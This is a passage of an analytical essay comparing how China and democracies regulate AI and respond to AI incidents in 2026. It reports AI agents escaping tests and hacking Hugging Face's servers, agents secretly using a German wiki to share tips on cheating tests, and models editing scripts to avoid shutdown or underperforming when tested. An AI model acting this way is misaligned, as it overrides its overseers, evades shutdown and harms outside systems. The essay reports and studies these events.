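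Nuclear power shows why such a comparison would be difficult. The three best-known accidents at commercial power stations are Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Two happened in democracies and one in a dictatorship. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that democracies have run three quarters of the world's reactors. If reactors were equally safe everywhere, the chance that exactly one of three accidents would happen in an authoritarian state is

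3 × 1/4 × (3/4)² = 42 per cent.

Now suppose that authoritarian reactors were three times as likely to have an accident. Half of all accidents would then happen in authoritarian states, and the chance of exactly one in three would be

3 × (1/2)³ = 38 per cent.

The record fits both assumptions about equally well, because three accidents are too few to show even a threefold difference in safety, though a difference that large would matter greatly to people living near a reactor.

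Including other industrial disasters could enlarge the sample, but they vary widely. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal killed thousands of people in democratic India. The 1975 Banqiao dam collapse killed tens of thousands in China, where the government kept the scale of the disaster secret for decades. Each killed more people than hundreds of ordinary accidents combined, so the results of a study of total deaths would depend heavily on which years and kinds of disaster it included.

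Earthquakes also differ from dangerous technologies in that no company makes money from them or lobbies against admitting the danger. Governments know roughly where earthquakes happen and which buildings will survive. If Keefer and colleagues are right that governments prepare best for dangers they meet often, even countries that handle earthquakes well may be poorly prepared for a technology that has not yet caused a disaster.

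Averages may be the wrong measure if one catastrophe could outweigh every success. Authoritarian states tend to have more extreme results than democracies, as Sah's theory of centralised rule predicts. According to Tudor, they have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies in every decade since the 1960s. Pandemic deaths only weakly suggest the same pattern. In the island study, seven countries under the personal rule of one leader had 229 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 160 elsewhere, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the comparison included only non-island countries.

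Researchers could get more cases by studying small accidents, such as fatal ones in mines and factories, but they would face the reporting problem again and couldn't use excess deaths to get around it. The Shanxi mine accidents that led to 41 convictions in 2026 killed 54 people over 16 years, far too few to show up in the death rate of a province with tens of millions of people.

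## Does China regulate AI faster and more firmly?

China regulated what AI systems show and tell people before the European Union or the United States did. It has done much less to make companies check whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its operators' control. Most of China's AI rules deal with content, which matters for the claim that authoritarian states restrict dangerous technologies sooner.

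### Four sets of rules in four years

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet. The CAC and a few ministries can jointly issue binding rules without a vote in the legislature, so few bodies can block a rule.

China's first AI rules dealt with recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, news and goods that people see online. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft in August 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Companies must register influential algorithms with the government and let users turn off personalised recommendations. Companies that use algorithms to assign work, such as food deliveries, must also respect workers' rights to pay and rest.

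The next rules covered synthetic media, meaning text, images, sound or video that software generates or alters, including deepfakes. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) translates the January 2022 draft. The final version took effect a year later. Rules on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

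The CAC then issued detailed labelling rules in March 2025, which took effect that September. They implement labelling requirements from the three earlier sets of rules, as Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) explains. An AI-generated picture now needs a visible label and a hidden one in the file that identifies the company whose service made it.

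The table shows when comparable rules took effect elsewhere.

| Subject | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | August 2023, for the largest platforms | No general federal law |
| Labels on synthetic media | January 2023, with more detail from September 2025 | August 2026 | No general federal law |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | August 2025, for the underlying models | No general federal law |
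| Catastrophic risks from the most capable models | No specific binding rule | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026, in California |

China was about 17 months ahead of the EU on recommendation algorithms and more than three years ahead on labels. It gained much of this time by regulating one kind of product at a time. The EU put most of its rules into a single AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Narrow rules are also easier to revise. When the CAC wanted more precise labels, it could require them without reopening its other rules. This is close to the piecemeal method that Popper recommended, but China lacks the free criticism he thought the method needed.

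The CAC has kept up this pace. Since 15 July 2026, companies offering human-like AI companions have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and may not offer minors virtual intimate relationships (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). These are real restrictions on a popular product, but China comes last in the table on catastrophic risks.

### What the CAC gave up in 2023

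The generative AI rules took only four months to get from a draft to taking effect, but they became much weaker on the way.

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Development and use of generative AI | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to improve it |
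| After a banned answer | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Users | Must give their real identity | No such requirement |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan | No fines of their own, only those in other laws |

Some of this was a sensible correction. Developers train their models on huge amounts of internet text, and none could guarantee that all of it was true. Chinese companies and academics had complained about the draft, and the regulator listened even though they couldn't vote it out. Six other agencies also signed the final version, including the state planning agency and the science ministry, both of which are supposed to promote technology.

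The exemption for research and development is harder to defend, because a model can be dangerous before the public uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Chinese company could run a similar test without having to follow the generative AI rules.

Even the weaker rules held companies back for a while. The Chinese search company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after the government had approved it. American law had not delayed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released without asking any government for permission. The Chinese government, however, was mainly worried about what Ernie Bot would say.

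### The general AI law

China has been much slower to pass a general AI law. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it was preparing a draft for the legislature, and it repeated this in 2024. Its 2025 plan no longer mentioned the law.

Officials began promising a national AI law again in 2026. In August a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, and in November the state planning agency announced that it would also speed up the legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no national law specifically on AI. The EU, with its 27 governments and an elected parliament, had passed one in 2024. Truex found that China often misses its own deadlines for laws, and AI seems to be another example.

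The planning agency also announced safety standards for the whole life of a model, from its training data to its use, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Developers would have to disclose safety risks, accidents and vulnerabilities. The government would give companies time to adapt and would set up sandboxes where they can try out new products under supervision. Officials would also review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones. If the government does all this, it will have better information and be better able to correct mistakes. But the plan could take years to become law.

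China has also led the development of 78 international technical standards for AI, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 49 are for particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing, and the other 29 cover shared subjects such as data, security and how people interact with machines. China has worked with other countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models. International standards are usually voluntary unless a government writes them into its own rules.

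Counting regulations exaggerates how much China restricts AI. An official told reporters that Chinese authorities have written about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). But the official's examples included guidelines for increasing the use of AI in schools, commerce and health care.

### Rules and advice

China's most detailed official document on AI safety is a non-binding framework. TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first edition in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance and has released a new edition every September since.

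The framework treats loss of control as a serious risk. The first edition said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The second edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that altered a script to avoid shutdown, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control.

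TC260 attributes these examples to reports from the AI industry. The attack on real systems matches what OpenAI had disclosed about the Hugging Face break-in. So Chinese regulators are probably learning about loss of control partly from American companies that publicly admitted their mistakes.

The framework is much vaguer about what anyone should do to prevent a catastrophe. It calls promoting innovation the "first priority", and for catastrophic risks it proposes studying norms that countries could agree on. Companies don't legally have to follow the framework, though regulators can judge them against it, as Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explained on state television. The overseas Chinese site 华侨网 reposted the interview as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Mills's article is therefore wrong to describe the framework as mandatory. It could still affect companies, since few will want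 to explain to the CAC why they ignored it.

In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at noticing, interrupting and reversing an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The Straits Times reported that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. They are more specific than the safety framework but rank below the formal rules on labels and generative AI.

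### Fines and takedowns in 2026

China does enforce its binding rules. In April 2026 the CAC announced that three products from ByteDance, the creator of TikTok and one of China's largest technology companies, had failed to label AI content properly. The products were the video editor Jianying, the image and video generator Jimeng, and Maoxiang, an app for chatting with AI characters. According to Reuters, the CAC summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalised the people responsible, but gave no details of the penalties. Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that inspectors had found the failures themselves.

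The CAC also ran a nationwide campaign against the misuse of AI, mainly targeting false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. By September 2026 it had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). No Western regulator has done anything on this scale, and many democracies would consider it censorship.

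The penalties for companies look fairly mild. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) lists ten recent cases that the CAC published in September. Two were about AI, and eight were about ordinary cybersecurity or personal data. Six of those eight led to fines.

- A company in Sichuan ran a small program inside the messaging app WeChat that generated text and pictures. It had not labelled them or done the required security assessment. The CAC ordered the program offline.
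- A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that passed users' questions on to other companies' models, also without a security assessment. The local regulator gave it a warning and ordered it to correct the problem and deal strictly with the staff responsible.

Neither AI company had to pay a fine, but the takedown was still a serious penalty, because losing its product can hurt a small company more than a fine. The CAC did not name either company, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it treats large and small companies alike.

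China's maximum fine for serious cybersecurity violations, under a law in force since January 2026, is 10 million yuan (about 1.5 million dollars), which ByteDance takes in within minutes. California's limit is even lower, at 1 million dollars per violation, while the EU can fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Chinese government has stronger penalties than fines, such as the app-store ban it imposed on Didi, but there is little sign that it has used them against a leading AI developer over a catastrophic risk.

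### Testing for subversion

China already makes developers test their models before release, mainly to find out whether they produce forbidden content. Most companies that want to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. TC260 published the basic requirements for this assessment in early 2024. They list 31 risks in five groups, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the government or damaging the country's image. The other groups cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of individual rights and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

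The requirements are precise. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions and must put at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90 per cent acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it should not answer. But it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set, which includes acceptable questions about Chinese politics and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss China.

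The same document devotes one sentence to catastrophic risks. It tells companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy or change itself, and to watch for models that could help someone write malicious software or make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test or required score for these abilities.

A new safety benchmark may do little to change this. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry invited companies to help build it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and cover 31 risks in five categories. The 2024 requirements also cover 31 risks in five categories, which suggests that the benchmark will mostly reuse the existing list. The robustness tests could still help against dangerous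 misuse, because they include attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

Chinese companies have also volunteered little information about their models' dangerous abilities. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that none of the leading Chinese developers had published a safety policy explaining what abilities it would test for and what it would do if it found them. The paper also found no published results of such tests for DeepSeek's latest open model, though an anonymous source has claimed that DeepSeek runs them privately. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a detailed policy, but it is a research institute and does not build China's leading models.

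This does not seem to have changed much by December 2026. Some of the best public evidence about a Chinese model that year came from Britain, whose AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could get around a test environment's restrictions. Under China's standards, developers may hire outside evaluators, and outside researchers are expected to examine open models. But The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies.

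The 2025 paper is fairly optimistic about what China could do. The government's national emergency plan already puts AI safety incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. A regulator that can make every chatbot pass a test with thousands of questions could also make a few leading developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons. Designing that test is harder than writing questions about politics and would require scientists with the right expertise. But China has plenty of scientists, so the main obstacle is probably that the government hasn't made this a priority.

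### A party that fears losing power

The best argument that China will restrict AI in time rests on the Communist Party's fear of losing power, not on China's current rules. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the political scientist Victor Shih argued that this fear will make the party want brakes on AI. The party has spent decades making sure that no general, billionaire or religious movement can challenge it, and it has little reason to make an exception for AI. An American company might take a chance on a system it doesn't fully control because it could become extremely rich. Party leaders already have power, so they have more to lose.

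Some writers on online AI risk forums go further and conclude that China might be a safer steward of very powerful AI than the United States. Several facts support this view. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". The technology crackdown showed that the government can stop even the largest private companies. In September, the Chinese and American leaders agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to ifeng.

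The party's selfish motives are not a reason to dismiss this argument, since Sen's explanation of why democracies prevent famines also relies on selfish politicians. An AI system that might take over a country threatens its rulers among the first, whereas Mao had nothing to fear from villagers' hunger. Loss of control of AI could therefore be one of the few dangers for which a dictator's incentives are as good as an elected leader's.

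But Shih's argument leaves open what the party is afraid of. So far it has mostly restricted subversive speech. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in a magazine published by the CAC that hostile forces were using AI to spread political rumours, which he called "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security" (China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026)). He also wrote about cyberattacks, espionage and warfare, and called for a platform to monitor risks and give early warnings. A party that fears rumours may build excellent filters for them and still miss a model that hides its abilities during tests. The filters might even give officials false confidence that they have the technology under control.

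The power to stop a dangerous AI project is also useless if nobody tells the government about the danger. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese AI company discovers that its new model has been deceiving its testers. The engineer can warn a manager, the CAC or the party. If they do nothing, telling reporters or posting the results online would be very risky, as Li Wenliang found when he warned a few friends about a new disease. Officials may also hesitate to pass the warning on, because China's best AI companies are a source of national pride and their success helps their supporters' careers. The leaders in Beijing would certainly want to know, but the warning might not reach them, just as Soviet leaders were not told that their reactors could explode.

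Finally, party leaders are afraid of falling behind the United States. Chen Yixin called AI a new strategic battleground among major powers and asked for more research into Chinese chips and software. TC260's framework lists foreign export controls among the security risks of AI because they could cut China off from chips. When the American company Anthropic called for slower AI development, Global Times, a party newspaper, attacked this as a Cold War tactic. If the party thinks losing the race would threaten its rule, the fear Shih describes could make it develop AI faster. This weakens the case that China would be safer than the United States, though it does not make China worse, since American leaders have a similar motive.

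### Lenient by design

Angela Zhang, who wrote about the technology crackdown in *High Wire*, thinks foreigners misunderstand China's AI rules. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she argues that the rules are lenient and do little to protect the public. She thinks their main purpose is to show companies, investors and local officials that the government supports the industry, and to help them work together. She expects this to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American competitors, but warns that regulation could fall behind the technology, which could lead to accidents or even disasters.

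Much of the evidence supports her. The CAC removed the fines from its generative AI rules and exempted research, and its penalties in 2026 were mostly warnings and orders. Her view fits the rules on political content less well. Companies have to spend a lot of time on filters and tests, and Baidu waited months for permission to launch its chatbot. The government seems lenient about most of what AI companies do, as long as their products don't threaten the party's control of information.

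Research on Chinese AI governance published in 2025 also found that the state collaborates more than people usually assume, with companies and experts helping to shape the rules. Consistent with this, TC260 wrote its latest framework with research institutes and companies, and the industry ministry's research centre asked companies to help build its benchmark. Working closely with companies can give a regulator technical knowledge it would otherwise lack. But it also lets companies argue against expensive tests, and China has no independent press or opposition party to argue the other side. American companies lobby too, but their critics can publish what they find.

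If China's AI rules follow the pattern that Zhang described in *High Wire*, a serious accident would suddenly end this leniency. The government could probably shut down every chatbot in the country within days. But Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, and TC260's framework points out that nobody can repair every copy of an open model once people have it.

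## Have the press, courts and elections corrected mistakes about AI in democracies?

Britain took thirty years to publish the full report on the Windscale fire. When AI systems escaped from their developers' tests in 2026, people in democratic countries heard about it within days or months. Companies changed some of their practices as a result. Governments asked questions, issued subpoenas and filed lawsuits, but by early December none appeared to have penalised a company over the escapes.

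### Who found the escapes of 2026

In mid-July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described the attacker as an autonomous AI system. The company did not yet know whose system it was, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for admitting this quickly, but Hugging Face had already gone public and hired forensic specialists, so investigators might soon have traced the agents anyway.

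On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report that made the company look worse. In late May an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, and on 27 June a monitoring tool had raised an alert, but staff decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company also found its training may have accidentally encouraged this behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published an independent assessment the same day.

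In the weeks after the intrusion, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. They may have searched harder because OpenAI had shown them what to look for. Chernobyl's operators never got this kind of help, because another ministry kept the Leningrad accident secret from them.

OpenAI was less open about an earlier incident. In the spring its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it for about two months to exchange messages, including tips on cheating in tests. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed this from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI employees had known for weeks, and that some said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI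 denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It confirmed the incident on 5 September and promised a framework for disclosing such events.

Two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of other cases like the one at Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reported that Ryan said the company had refused to answer. Reporters and researchers got an admission within a day that the legislators had failed to get. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, complains that OpenAI also kept the wiki out of METR and Redwood's review, and argues that disclosure should be mandatory.

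The Chinese case was milder. On 6 August Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, announced that it had discovered that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the institute and its American counterpart had published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Neither Moonshot nor the institute immediately commented on the escape, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

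| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who exposed it | The victim | Outside researchers | An American security firm |
| First public report | Within days | Months later | About three weeks after Moonshot showed the model in Shanghai |
| Developer's response | Admission after five days, full report after six weeks | Confirmation the next day | No immediate comment |
| Official reaction | Subpoena and questions from the EU | Incident report to the EU | No known inquiry in China |

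Moonshot had much less to explain than OpenAI, because Kimi K3 did not attack anyone outside the test. Moonshot was also more open in that anyone can download K3, so an American firm could test it without asking permission. OpenAI says an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face, and outsiders could not test that model.

The two countries differed more in what happened next. OpenAI had to answer to state officials, the European Commission and a hostile press. No Chinese regulator appears to have announced an inquiry into K3, and a Chinese newspaper could have campaigned for one only if officials tolerated it.

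### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI seems to have learned from the intrusion. In May and June it had let tests continue after agents reached the internet. But on 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

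The company was less cautious about releasing its next model, Astra. It delayed the release in August while it reviewed its safety practices, then began rolling the model out in early September. By then, according to Nolan, the company had found in its own tests that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

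These pauses cost the companies money and may have prevented accidents. But the companies decided for themselves what counted as a reason to stop and when they had done enough. Outsiders now have better access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and in November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups. These evaluators can publish their findings, subject to some redactions, but they cannot order a company to stop.

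Courts could discourage companies from pausing AI development. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Elected politicians could resolve this by requiring pauses by law, since companies would then not need to agree with their rivals to pause.

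### The European Commission's questions

The EU's power to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's admission. The Commission's AI Office can demand information from a developer. If the answers are not good enough, it can test the model itself and ask for the source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

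The Commission started early but has moved slowly. Its officials were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 1 September it said it had sent questions to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two developers over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

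In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five months is short for a legal inquiry, but AI companies can release several new models in that time. The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on safety before its new powers took effect.

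The EU's AI Act may not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the intrusion probably falls outside its reporting rules. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act applies once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both positions.

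The official's reading makes practical sense, because Hugging Face suffered the same damage whether or not the model was on sale. A court might still require the Commission to follow the exemption's wording. China's generative AI rules also exempt research, so a slow democratic legislature and a fast authoritarian regulator both failed to foresee this problem.

Reporting deadlines have a similar gap. OpenAI sent the Commission a report about the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report came before the press found out. The EU code that OpenAI signed allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. As The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, the wiki incident caused no measurable harm and so had no obvious deadline. But warnings are most useful before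 anyone has suffered harm. If OpenAI had been required to report the alerts of May and June, someone outside the company might have asked why the tests were continuing.

The EU has also postponed part of its AI law. Companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing were supposed to meet the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026. An amendment in force from 27 July gave them until December 2027, and allowed longer for AI inside certain regulated products. One good reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were meant to follow were not ready, but industry had also lobbied hard for it. Until the duties apply, job applicants rejected by a faulty hiring system will have less protection and may never learn that the system was at fault.

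The same amendment banned AI apps that make fake nude pictures of people, effective 2 December 2026. The ban followed a scandal at the start of the year over such pictures from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. European legislators acted within a year on a harm that anyone could understand, but gave companies more time to deal with harms that are harder to see.

### What American law protects and requires

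The OpenAI employees who talked to Reuters about the wiki had good reason to stay anonymous, because California's SB 53 does not protect warnings to reporters. The law, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who warn their superiors, the state attorney general or federal authorities about catastrophic risks. It mainly covers employees whose job is to manage those risks. Large developers must also give these employees an internal channel for reporting dangers anonymously.

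SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger. But it defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki incident.

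New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers, but it takes effect only in January 2027 and adds no whistleblower protection. In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act that would cover employees nationwide. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

Publicity has sometimes worked faster than legislation. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Within about a week OpenAI began releasing former staff from the promise.

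The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Its allies in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered too burdensome. He also wants Congress to replace state laws with a single national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's and New York's laws will stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them, which from January 2027 will require Democratic votes.

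### Lawsuits

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. It is too early to know who will win, but most state attorneys general are elected, so they have a good reason to act on a danger that worries parents.

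Lawsuits can lead companies to change their products long before a judge rules. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. About a month later, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, barred children from open-ended conversations that November, after several families had sued.

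The intrusion at Hugging Face has led to many legal demands but no publicly known penalty. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. Bot Mutiny also lists a nonprofit's lawsuit under California's computer crime law and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

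In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, according to Claims Journal. The nonprofits rely on laws against unfair business practices, and few judges would want to halt an industry on that basis. Courts can deal more easily with harm they can measure in money. Anthropic, for example, settled authors' claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

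### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Regulators can act much faster when a technology already needs a permit, because nobody has to pass a law or win a lawsuit first. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

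Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so California acted on near misses. The state also had excellent information, because police officers had seen one of the cars drive improperly and the company could not have hidden it. The ban was narrow, and a week later Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

It could still be a false ban. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. If the cars are equally safe on freeways, the ban puts some passengers in more danger. But Waymo did this analysis itself, most of those miles were probably on city streets, and a good average is weak evidence of how the cars behave at roadworks. Carscoops reports that Waymo had issued two safety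 recalls by the end of November, one of which had no fix yet. California can lift the ban when the cars improve, so a mistaken ban would do fairly little harm.

American developers do not need a permit to train or test an advanced AI model. So even if someone had reported the problem when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, regulators would have had no permit to suspend.

### The 2026 midterms

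Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. These issues fit Popper's view that people can judge a government because they have lived with the results. Voters can feel all three directly, but hardly any have felt the effects of an AI agent escaping from a test.

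AI probably did not decide who controls Congress. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour stricter safety rules did well. These results are weak evidence of what voters wanted, because Democrats did so well that a group could look successful just by backing them. Transformer's main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks, so its writers may be more inclined than others to see the results as a victory for safety.

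The new majority can still make a difference, because it will control the committees that hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Ryan promised hearings on OpenAI if his party won the House, which it will control from January 2027. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but President Trump would have to sign it, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

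### Lobbying with the race against China

Companies that oppose AI rules often argue that regulation would let China win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. California's governor vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, which makes companies publish their safety policies but lets them choose their own tests.

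The governor gave other reasons for the veto, mainly that the bill focused on the size of models and paid too little attention to how people used them, so it is hard to say how much the talk of China mattered. But the industry has an advantage in any such fight, because it can stop a bill by persuading only one veto player.

The AI industry also has plenty of money. Leading the Future, a campaign group launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million. In its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

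The argument has some force. Kimi K3 rivals the best American models on industry benchmarks, and a country that restricts only its own developers may lose its lead without making the world much safer. But lobbyists can use the same argument against any rule, even one that would barely slow developers down. For example, having to report an escaped agent within a few days would hardly threaten OpenAI's lead.

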